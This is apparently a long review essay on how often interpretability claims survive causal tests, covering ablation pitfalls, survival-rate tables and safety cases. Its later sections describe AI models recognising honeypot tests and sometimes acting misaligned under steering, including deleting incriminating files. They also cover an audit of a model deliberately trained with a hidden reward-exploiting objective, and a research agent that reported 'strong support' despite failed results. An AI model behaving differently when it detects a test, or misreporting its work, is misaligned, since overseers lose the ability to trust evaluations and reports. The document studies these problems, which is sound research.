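| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |

A network may have two units, A and B, that can each produce a behaviour without the other. Removing one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the behaviour. Someone who ablates one unit at a time will wrongly conclude that the network needs neither. Someone looking for a circuit will find two that reproduce the output perfectly, one with only A and one with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help choose between them, because they are the same size.

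The last row of the table resolves the ambiguity, because setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output to 1, which would not happen if only B affected the output. In a real network, it is hard to know which components to change. BERT has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, and removing any one pair would not disable a function with three backups.

### Activations that no input produces

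Suppose two numbers in a layer always rise and fall together, so ordinary inputs produce points near (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Copying only the first number from a (−1, −1) run into a (1, 1) run gives (−1, 1), a combination that never occurs on ordinary inputs, although each value does. This does no harm if later layers use only the first number. But if a later unit activates when the two numbers differ, the patch activates a unit that ordinary inputs leave inactive, and the experimenter may mistake its effect for part of the normal mechanism.

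*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution, and classifies these shifts as harmless or pernicious. It also notes that some experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15.

The software library *reward-lens* (2026) includes an automatic check for this problem. It records a component's activations on ordinary inputs, computes their mean μ and covariance Σ, and measures how far a patched activation a lies from them:

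D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

If both numbers in the example have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, then D is about 1.0 for (1, 1) and 4.5 for (−1, 1). The library flags activations with D above 2. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two runs, and harmless otherwise.

A flag is a reason to investigate further, but it does not establish whether an effect is spurious. The rule depends on the size of the effect, so it would also flag a large effect that came from the network's normal mechanism. The threshold also needs adjusting for the number of dimensions, because in a normal distribution with 768 dimensions, a typical natural activation has a D of about √768, or 28.

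### Averages that hide opposite effects

Suppose that steering raises the probability of the intended answer by 0.3 on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the other 30%. The average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.2 = +0.15, which looks like a moderate success even though steering has the opposite of the intended effect on 30% of prompts.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes two real cases in which an average effect hid differences between individual examples. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average effect of a steering direction rose smoothly with its strength, but a significant fraction of individual questions moved the wrong way. In GPT-2's name task, an SAE feature seemed important on average but was active for only one of the two possible name orders.

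The note recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. It also warns against removing examples until the variance is small, because that means choosing the data to fit the claim. Splitting the prompts by a property chosen in advance, such as name order, avoids that problem but reveals only differences someone thought to look for.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch a single direction within a component, because a concept may occupy only part of it. Makelov and colleagues show how this can produce the right answer by the wrong route. A network with three hidden units is enough to demonstrate the problem:

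- The relay unit copies the input x and passes it to the output with a weight of 1.
- The disconnected unit also copies x, but its output weight is 0.
- The dormant unit is always 0, but its output weight is 2.

The output is therefore x + 2 × 0 = x. Leave the relay unit alone and plot the other two on a plane, with the disconnected unit on the horizontal axis and the dormant unit on the vertical one. Natural activations all lie on the horizontal axis, at (1, 0) when x is 1 and (−1, 0) when x is −1. Now patch from the run with x = −1 into the run with x = 1 along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The two points have projections of −1/√2 and 1/√2 onto this diagonal, so the patched point is

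(1, 0) + (−1/√2 − 1/√2) v = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1).

The dormant unit has moved from 0 to −1, so the output becomes 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, as the experimenter would expect if the diagonal carried the value of x.

| What the experimenter patches | Disconnected unit | Dormant unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Disconnected unit | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dormant unit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both units | −1 | 0 | 1 |
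| The diagonal | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The diagonal direction combines two units. One varies but has no effect on the output, and the other would affect the output if it changed but never varies. Patching along the diagonal therefore changes the output, while patching both units completely does not, which exposes the problem.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used gradient descent to search one MLP for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. A similar search could find an even stronger direction in an MLP with random weights.

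They also found a direction that passed these checks in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output and from which later layers read. Patching this direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model usually favoured the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the name movers, and it was 123.6% when they patched the entire residual stream at that point. They recommend searching for directions at such bottlenecks, where no signal from earlier layers can bypass the patch.

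"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" reports that patching certain directions in GPT-2 XL's MLPs changed which fact the model recalled, although patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. The paper also proves that any such patch has a matching edit to the MLP's weights. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where causal tracing had not located them.

### Is it an illusion?

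Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the geometry and agree that it will be common, but they reject the label. They argue that the test for an illusion also condemns sound explanations. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that the relay unit carries the signal. With the units in the order disconnected, dormant, relay, the output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the relay direction splits into two parts:

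(0, 0, 1) = (0, 0.4, 0.2) + (0, −0.4, 0.8).

The part (0, −0.4, 0.8) has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching the relay direction from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching with only (0, 0.4, 0.2) changes it to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. The relay unit would therefore count as an illusion by the test that exposed the MLP direction.

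The 20% figure depends on using a vector shorter than 1. Patching along a direction normally requires a unit-length vector, and when this one is rescaled to unit length, it gives the full effect and the relay unit passes. But the misleading diagonal then passes too, because the output depends on only one direction. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the relay unit. Removing the ignored part is therefore a poor test in this network, with or without rescaling. Patching both non-relay units still separates the two explanations, and Makelov and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment on the whole MLP.

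Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction reversed the model's choice of name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own work on another model, such rates were around 85%. Their criticism of the name experiment is fair, but it has less force for the factual prompts, where the patches did change the answers.

Part of the disagreement is about what a successful patch should establish. It shows that a direction can control the output, which may be all that someone who wants to steer a model needs. A claim that the network ordinarily uses that direction requires more evidence, because patching along a direction like the diagonal can change the output even when the network doesn't ordinarily use it.

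### Moving a head's role to another prompt

Copying a head's entire activation avoids the problem with searched-for directions, but researchers can still misdescribe what the head carries. Quirke arranges the evidence for a head's role as a ladder with four rungs:

1. Necessity: removing the head damages the behaviour.
2. Decodability: a probe can read the task from the head's activation.
3. Same-prompt repair: restoring the activation undoes the damage.
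4. Cross-prompt transfer: copying the activation into another prompt makes the model perform the original prompt's computation.

Qwen's time-arithmetic head passed the tests on the first three rungs. Removing it together with four other heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on time-arithmetic prompts and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the head while the model read the prompt repaired most of the damage caused by removing it, but restoring it during the answer repaired only 6%. One would expect this if the head carries the instruction to add.

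The interpretation failed the fourth rung because the same-operation control moved the score more (1.338) than the supposed transfer of addition did (1.209). Without the control, the 1.209 shift would have looked like a partial success. Copying also made unrelated and impossible answers more likely, so it was evidently moving general context from the other prompt.

Eight heads or sets of heads passed the first three rungs and mattered mainly while the model read the prompt, and all eight failed the fourth rung. One head in Llama repaired all the damage on questions about digits but changed the transferred answer's log-probability by only 0.001.

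Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of computation, and tested attention heads but not MLPs or larger groups of components. It is also unclear whether the test would have detected a real instruction. A known function vector raised Qwen's success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small model trained for the purpose, a patch could override the requested operation in one of three training runs. The failures show that passing the first three rungs does not guarantee passing the fourth, but they leave open whether some component carries the instruction.

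### Many explanations that pass

Even flawless experiments may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute it as "either, and not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit.

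They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. They then looked for places where the network might carry out either of two candidate algorithms. To test a match, they swapped activations between runs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

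The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but in the dispute over group multiplication, researchers themselves proposed rival accounts that each passed some tests.

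Causal tests can mislead partly because the experimenter has so much freedom in matching a network to an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied tests that use a function, called an alignment map, to convert activations into the algorithm's variables. The experimenter replaces one variable with its value from another run, converts the result back into activations and checks the output. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if there is no limit on the map's complexity.

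One of these assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations. If this holds, the activations identify the input, and a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's variables from it. The map then does the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network, much as a large probe can memorize tags that a language model never learned. On the name task, such maps reached 100% accuracy in language models with random weights.

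Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids this trivial result, but it assumes that the network stores the information linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off a map's accuracy against its complexity. But they found that, as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity a match requires may be informative.

### Controls from networks that have learned nothing

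In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "active" spots in its brain, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which interpretability can go wrong:

- *Estimation error:* the result depends on the random seed, the sample or the number of comparisons.
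- *Misspecification:* even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly.
- *Non-identifiability:* several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch:* the experiment measures something other than what the claim is about.

To check whether a method would find an explanation anywhere, the paper recommends applying it to copies of the network with random weights. Scrambling a network before drawing its saliency maps is an early example of this control. If k of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

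p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper used 100 random networks to test three probing results. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer of BERT, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech were distinguishable only at the middle layers. For the latitude and longitude of named places in Pythia-160m, a small language model, the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. By the last layers, the trained model did clearly better than versions in which everything after the embeddings was random.

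The sentiment result shows that probe accuracy could not separate what BERT had learned from what a probe can detect from the words alone after they pass through random layers. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Other controls test different things, and randomizing a single block, for example, tests whether a result depends on what that block learned.

Comparing against a random network does not help to choose between explanations that both fit the trained network. In the example with A and B, a circuit containing only A or only B could easily outperform a random network, but either circuit would be incomplete.

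### Which tests to combine

A single causal test can lead to a confident but wrong conclusion, and some of these errors become visible only when a second test disagrees. If patching a component changes the output but ablating it does not, another component may be doing the same job. If patching one direction changes the output but patching the whole component does not, a likely explanation is that the first patch activated a dormant pathway.

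| Possible error | Tests to combine | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A needed component looks unnecessary | Single and joint ablation, plus the direct effect with later layers held fixed | Backups that nobody included |
| An effect comes from unnatural activations | Patching with values from real inputs, plus a check on how far the result lies from natural activations | Rare combinations that the check treats as normal |
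| A direction works through a dormant pathway | Patching the direction and the whole component, then repeating the search at a bottleneck | Directions that can control the output but ordinarily have little influence |
| An average hides opposite effects | The mean, the spread, and separate results for groups chosen in advance | Groups that nobody thought of |
| A component carries general context and not the claimed computation | Transfer between prompts, with same-operation and same-answer controls and a known positive case | Computations spread over several components |
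| The method finds explanations in any network | The same analysis on randomized networks | Rival explanations of the trained network |
| A rival explanation fits equally well | Interventions for which the rivals predict different outputs | Rivals that nobody has proposed |

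## How many claims survive, and why the rate is hard to state

Of 36 claims about particular networks that were based on a picture and were then tested, 15 held as stated and another 11 held after someone narrowed or changed them. The survival rate is therefore 42%, or 72% if revised claims count as survivors. Many of these claims are famous, often because a test overturned them or vividly supported them. A random sample would look different, so neither figure is an estimate for interpretability as a whole.

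### The count

The table lists the 36 tested claims and four untested ones. It leaves out claims about methods, such as whether gradients find the most informative pixels, and claims that began with a probe or another measurement, such as Othello-GPT's use of an internal board. When two claims about the same case largely overlap, it includes only one. "Unresolved" means the test could not distinguish the claim from an alternative.

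| Claim | Picture | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting in Breakout follows the tunnel | Heatmap | Moving the bricks | Refuted |
| The Breakout agent aims at tunnels | Heatmap | None of its play | Untested |
| The displayed score affects play in Amidar | Heatmap | Altering the score | Confirmed |
| The Amidar agent uses the score to follow a route | Heatmap | Altering the score | Unresolved |
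| Enemies in Amidar are brighter because they are near | Heatmap | Moving the enemies | Refuted |
| A classifier uses padding to recognize aeroplanes | Heatmap | Changing the padding | Confirmed |
| COVID-19 networks use laterality markers | Heatmap | Swapping the markers | Confirmed |
| CoinRun agents seek the coin | Heatmap | Moving the coin | Refuted |
| The CoinRun agent detects buzzsaws through one feature | Labelled feature | Removing the feature | Revised |
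| Unit 3b:379 responds to curves | Top images | Drawn curves | Confirmed |
| It responds only to curves | Top images | Other shapes and weaker activations | Revised |
| The network uses it to recognize round objects | Top images | None | Untested |
| Ten curve units cover all orientations | Top images | Rotated curves | Revised |
| BERT's neuron 221 responds to questions about songs | Top sentences | Other collections of text | Refuted |
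| CLIP's finance neuron responds to pictured and written money | Top images | Adding dollar signs | Confirmed |
| The finance neuron causes the piggy-bank error | Top images | None on the neuron | Untested |
| AlexNet needs its bed unit for bedrooms | Top images | Ablation | Confirmed |
| Sets of units in a GAN control objects | Labelled units | Switching units on and off | Confirmed |
| Image classifiers build whole shapes from parts | Feature visualization | Shuffling pieces | Revised |
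| BERT's attention to separators has little effect | Attention map | Small changes to weights | Confirmed |
| BERT depends on its direct-object head | Attention map | None on that head | Untested |
| Bright spots in vision transformers are storage | Attention map | Registers and restricted attention | Revised |
| Induction heads drive in-context learning in small models | Attention map | Ablation | Confirmed |
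| Induction heads drive learning from examples in larger models | Attention map | Ablation | Refuted |
| LLaMA-2's true–false direction affects its answers | Scatter plot | Steering | Confirmed |
| That direction tracks truth and not likelihood | Scatter plot | Steering | Unresolved |
| GPT models store facts in middle-layer MLP weights | Tracing heatmap | Editing other layers | Contested |
| Two heads explain induction on real text | Circuit | Causal scrubbing | Revised |
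| GPT-2's name movers copy names | Circuit | Reading out and ablating heads | Confirmed |
| 26 heads fully explain how GPT-2 picks a name | Circuit | Joint ablation | Refuted |
| GPT-2 discards repeated names | Circuit | New sentences | Revised |
| Modular-addition networks use a few frequencies | Weight plot | Removing frequencies | Confirmed |
| They add by rotation | Weight plot | Varying the inputs' distance | Revised |
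| Group networks multiply matrices | Circuit | Interventions and proofs | Contested |
| Qwen's disclaimer feature produces disclaimers | Labelled feature | Steering | Revised |
| Stop-sign features make a driving model brake | Labelled feature | Steering | Revised |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku adds through separate paths | Attribution graph | Inverting features | Confirmed |
| Labelled groups control Gemma-2-2B's answers | Attribution graph | Swapping groups | Confirmed |
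| Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme in advance | Attribution graph | Adding and suppressing features | Confirmed |
| Other models choose it at the line break too | Attribution graph | Steering and patching | Revised |

The totals are 15 confirmed, 11 revised, 6 refuted, 2 contested, 2 unresolved and 4 untested. If s of the n tested claims survive, the survival rate is s/n, here 15/36. The four untested claims could all fail or all pass, so the share of all N = 40 that would survive lies between

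s/N = 15/40 ≈ 38% and (s + N − n)/N = 19/40 ≈ 48%.

If the contested and unresolved claims could also still go either way, the upper bound rises to 23/40, or 58%.

These figures depend on which claims one includes and how one divides them. GPT-2's name circuit takes up three rows, each with a different outcome, and someone who counted it as one claim could have defended any of the three outcomes. Adding seven claims about Othello-GPT, BERT's grammar and the sentiment neuron would leave the rate at 42% (18 of 43). But most of the omitted claims about methods failed or needed revision, so including them would lower the rate considerably.

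Whether a claim survives also depends on its wording. Four rows contain claims that a unit responds *only* to something, that a set of units covers *everything*, or that a few heads *fully* explain a behaviour. Three of these needed revision and one failed. It is easier to confirm that a component does something than that it does nothing else, or that no other component is involved.

### When most claims have no test

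The interval above is narrow because the table consists mainly of cases that someone tested. It is much wider for the literature on game-playing agents, where Atrey and colleagues found further experimental evidence for only 3 of 46 claims. If all three passed, the survival rate among tested claims would be 100%, but the share of all 46 that would survive could be anywhere from 3/46 (about 7%) to 100%. If all three failed, that share could be anywhere from 0 to 43/46 (about 93%).

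The width of the range is the same in both cases because it equals the untested share, (N − n)/N. Researchers would have to test 42 of the 46 claims to narrow it to 10 percentage points by testing alone. One of the three "tests" consisted of more saliency maps, so the range is actually slightly wider. With two tested claims that both passed, the lower bound is 4%.

Testing a random sample would take less work than testing all 46 claims. If 20 were chosen at random and tested, the untested claims would probably resemble the tested ones, and ordinary sampling error would replace the worst-case bounds. The three claims tested so far were not chosen at random, so their results don't support this kind of estimate.

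### Who chooses what to test

Suppose 100 claims are in circulation, half of them true, and tests never err. Authors test 40 claims they expect to pass, of which 30 are true, and report a survival rate of 75%. Critics test 40 that look doubtful, of which 10 are true, and report 25%. Both groups report their results honestly, but neither rate matches the 50% for all 100 claims. If the authors then leave half of their 10 failures unpublished, their published rate rises to 30/35, or 86%.

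The table shows signs of this. In nearly all 15 confirmed rows, the claim passed a test run by the group that proposed it. Outsiders more often revised, refuted or contested a claim, as they did with the coin, the two-head diagram and addition by rotation. Authors may have picked easier tests, or critics may have picked weaker claims, and the table is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Publication also filters critics' results, because a paper reporting that a well-known circuit works as described is hard to present as news.

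Psychology gives some idea of how strong such filters can be. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues in which 96% of 152 standard psychology papers reported positive results. Among 71 Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results, 44% did. Part of this 52-percentage-point gap may be because researchers use Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses.

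*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) is unusual in reporting all 141 hypotheses its researchers tested about the geometry of representations in models trained on biological data. About 70 results were clearly negative, 30 were inconclusive and 40 at least leaned towards supporting the hypothesis. Fewer than 15 hypotheses, roughly 10% of the total, survived the strictest control. These tests were statistical comparisons with chance, not interventions, so the 10% figure can't be used to estimate how many claims survive causal tests. But if the researchers had published only the hypotheses that survived, readers would have seen no failures.

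Some failures are public but hard to find. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that replications, negative results and small counterexamples often appear in forum posts, Discord servers and private correspondence, so even a count of the tests already run would miss many of them.

### What literature reviews measure

Reviews of whole literatures avoid the bias towards famous cases, but they measure how researchers support their claims, not whether the claims are true. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) examined 312 papers that each introduced a method for explaining models, published at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three evaluated its method only by showing examples, though that share was falling, and one in five ran a study with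 users.

Quantitative evaluation does not guarantee a better test, however. Among the papers that measured something, coherence was among the most commonly evaluated properties, and it often means agreement with what people already expect the explanation to be. An explanation could score well on coherence because it hides a shortcut the model uses. Nauta and colleagues found that researchers evaluated correctness, meaning faithfulness to the model, less often.

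*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten more recent papers, chosen for the purpose and coded by one person. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an experiment to single out the claimed cause. One such condition is that a patch does not activate a dormant pathway. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three did so in part.

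Two people then coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. Neither found a dedicated section in any of them. The number of papers that substituted a score for an assumption ranged from 19 to 26, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the coders' agreement was 0.56 on the type of claim, 0.52 on whether the paper tested its assumptions, 0.43 on substitution and only 0.26 on whether the paper disclosed any assumptions.

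Lin and Liu warn against reading these counts as estimates of prevalence. An abstract cannot contain a dedicated section, so finding none in 30 abstracts is weak evidence about the full papers. The coding of the ten full papers also looks harsh in at least one case, the original study of GPT-2's name circuit. That study was coded as having no test of assumptions, although its own worst-case search showed that the circuit was incomplete.

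*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* reports the largest count of individual claims, a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. Language models did most of the coding, with some human checks. Of the claims they could score, 53.5% used wording, such as "the circuit", that could suggest more than the method supports. The rate fell to 47% when conventional phrases did not count. When seven models coded the same claims under identical instructions, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%.

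A strongly worded claim can still be true, and the pilot study describes a paper with overstated language whose findings several groups had replicated. The coders also searched for replications of each claim and recorded whether they had succeeded. Those records could have given something close to a field-wide survival rate, but the study does not report one, and the replication tables are commented out in its analysis script.

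### Letting AI systems repeat the experiments

Since 2026, AI agents have made it much easier to rerun interpretability studies. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads a study's report, runs its code and tries to reproduce its results. They applied it to ten replications of published work and ten open-ended projects, all done by the same kind of AI research agent, and to ten code repositories written by people.

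In one replication, the research agent tried to confirm GPT-2's name circuit. Its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, compared with 87% for the original circuit, so on average it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. The agent still concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, perhaps because the published conclusion was in its training data. In another project, removing the proposed circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components, which contradicted the claim that the circuit was important.

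The replication does not refute the original circuit, because a faulty experiment is a more likely explanation for its results. But anyone who counted successes by the conclusions of replication reports would have wrongly included this one.

More than 90% of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but this does not mean that 90% of claims were false, because many failures were missing packages, mismatched array sizes or broken files. An item also counted as failed if it failed in any of three runs. The system seems useful for finding errors, since it caught 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers identified and found 51 more.

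*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing claims independently. It gave three AI systems the central claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and let them design their own experiments. Human experts gave the best system 83% to 92% on four aspects of its work, such as experimental design. But these scores measure the quality of the tests, not how many of the 16 claims passed. One criterion also rewards agreement with the original paper, or a plausible explanation for any disagreement, so a system could score well by explaining away a refutation.

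Reproducing a result establishes less than confirming an interpretation, because a researcher could reproduce a saliency map exactly and still be wrong about why the network made its decision. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that AI systems reproduced 1,694 of 2,190 claims from 20 papers, or 77%. A separate grader applied fixed numerical rules and ignored the agent's own verdict, which would have caught the −4.2% error.

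### A study that would give a rate

No published study appears to estimate what share of interpretability claims survive causal tests. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) is a good model for such a study. Researchers randomly selected papers from 54 journals, had reviewers approve each protocol in advance, and completed new tests of 274 positive claims from 164 papers. They found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 151 claims, or 55%.

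An equivalent study of interpretability could proceed as follows:

1. **List the claims.** The list should cover conference papers, laboratory websites and forums, and record every claim that someone drew from a picture, including those with no test.
2. **Sample at random.** One claim from each of 200 papers would give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points if half survived.
3. **Fix the prediction.** Before any experiment, the testers would state the intervention, the control, the measure and the results that would count as confirmed, revised or refuted. They would report claims too vague to score as a separate group.
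4. **Use independent testers.** They should have no stake in the answer, and a journal should agree to publish whatever they find.

Stating predictions before testing would require researchers to change their usual practice. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues do not require preregistration, although individual researchers sometimes do it. Testers would also have to decide in advance how consistent an effect must be, because Lee and colleagues report that the same intervention can have different effects on similar inputs.

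The study would need to measure its own errors as well. Suppose that the chosen tests pass 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If half of the sampled claims pass, the share p that are true satisfies

0.5 = 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p),

so p is about 57%. The testers could estimate the two error rates on networks with known answers, such as models into which someone has deliberately built a circuit.

A sample can also stop being random once the work begins. In the social science study, researchers started replications for only 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers, and their choice depended on resources and expertise. In interpretability, claims about closed models such as Claude would be the hardest to test, because outsiders cannot edit the models' activations. Leaving out those claims would exclude some of the most widely discussed attribution graphs.

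Even a well-run study might not produce a single survival rate. When social scientists compared 13 definitions of a successful replication, the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Interpretability researchers would also have to decide how to define survival, starting with whether a revised claim counts.

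## What a safety case should require of interpretability evidence

Nobody has measured how often interpretability claims survive causal tests, so a developer who wants to rely on a claim has to support that particular claim. How much support it needs depends on what would go wrong if it were false. The developer can set this out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Regulators in some countries have long required operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs to write safety cases.

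A developer might claim in a safety case that an AI model will not sabotage its users' code, and cite as evidence that it sabotaged nothing in 100 tests. That evidence supports the claim only if, among other things, the tests resemble real work and the model does not behave better when it detects a test. Behavioural tests cannot easily check the second condition, so the developer may look for evidence in the model's internals.

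The harm from a wrong interpretation depends on its role in the safety case. If a suspicious feature only prompts someone to run another behavioural test, a wrong label wastes a little time. If interpretability is one of several lines of evidence, an error weakens the safety case but leaves its other support intact. If the whole argument rests on what a feature means, a wrong label can lead developers to deploy an unsafe model.

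### Test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) examines whether the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognized that it was being tested. Many of the tests were honeypots, scenarios in which a model could misbehave, apparently without detection. The model often wrote that such a scenario looked like a test.

The researchers first compared SAE features in an early training snapshot and the final model. On honeypot prompts, features labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text" were among the ten whose activity rose most. They measured activity only on the prompts, so the increases could not simply reflect the model's own remarks. But the ten also included features for word fragments, colons in structured data and JavaScript code. The rise in activity suggested which features to test but was weak evidence that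 they affected behaviour.

They also exaggerated the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, by choosing each word from the scores

new model's scores + α × (new model's scores − old model's scores).

With α at 1, remarks about tests became more frequent and often came earlier. This evidence does not depend on any feature label, and it supports the view that the tendency had grown between the two models.

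For the causal test, the researchers steered the model away from each of 14 directions at every token. Ten of the directions were features, and four were differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.

| Evaluation | Responses mentioning a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Most misaligned actions under steering |
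|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypots, steering along each of the 14 directions reduced remarks about tests, but most directions produced misaligned actions on 5% of prompts or fewer, and some produced none. Steering along ten random features at the same strength reduced the remarks less and produced no misaligned actions, so strong steering alone is not enough to cause misbehaviour. This control is a better match for the ten features among the 14 directions than for the four prompt-pair directions, whose strengths varied. Anthropic also tuned the strengths by hand to get large effects without garbling the text.

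In one honeypot, the steered model deleted incriminating files without any of the reasoning that usually accompanies such actions. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have degraded the model's reasoning somewhat. Anthropic also cannot rule out that some directions mix test recognition with ethical behaviour, in which case steering would have suppressed both.

The researchers also tested whether the features affect the model's behavior when it is not being steered. They collected 1,000 unsteered responses from the early snapshot and checked whether the four features they had first singled out predicted which responses were misaligned. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance, so they explain at most a small part of why the model behaved well in some responses and badly in others.

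Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognizing tests. Even under the most effective steering, the model took misaligned actions on the honeypots less often than Claude Sonnet 4, which did so about 11% of the time. That conclusion is modest enough for the evidence. It also weakens a safety case, because it casts doubt on the premise that test results predict real behaviour. If the interpretation is wrong, the result is some unnecessary effort on more realistic tests, which Anthropic recommends anyway.

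### Internal evidence in later system cards

In another system card, Anthropic used feature monitoring to follow up isolated cases of deception by omission, and devoted a section to the "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". If a model represents roleplay and deception similarly, a deception monitor may raise an alarm when the model is only playing a character.

Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card's methods, reports that researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and the researchers used gradients to identify causally important ones. Gradient scores still need to be checked by intervention, as Xie and Al-Moubayed's results for GPT-2 small showed.

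The question about tests had become more pressing by the end of June 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. In September, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low. Its stated reason was greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, rather than evidence from internal features.

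A safety case should also explain how its evidence leads to its verdict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog review of Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that misalignment risk remains low, but complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then judges by feel. He asks what result on its biological tests would have crossed the threshold. The same question applies to internal features, which support a verdict only if some reading of them would have changed it.

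### An audit with a known answer

System cards cannot show how often auditors miss problems, because nobody knows all the problems there were to find. Samuel Marks and colleagues avoided this limitation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by deliberately training a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

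Three teams found the planted objective, using SAE features, behavioural attacks and analysis of the training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. This is encouraging evidence that access to a model's internals and training data helps auditors. It is weaker evidence for interpretability alone, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Future exercises should include models with no hidden objective, to measure false alarms.

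### How much weight internal evidence can bear

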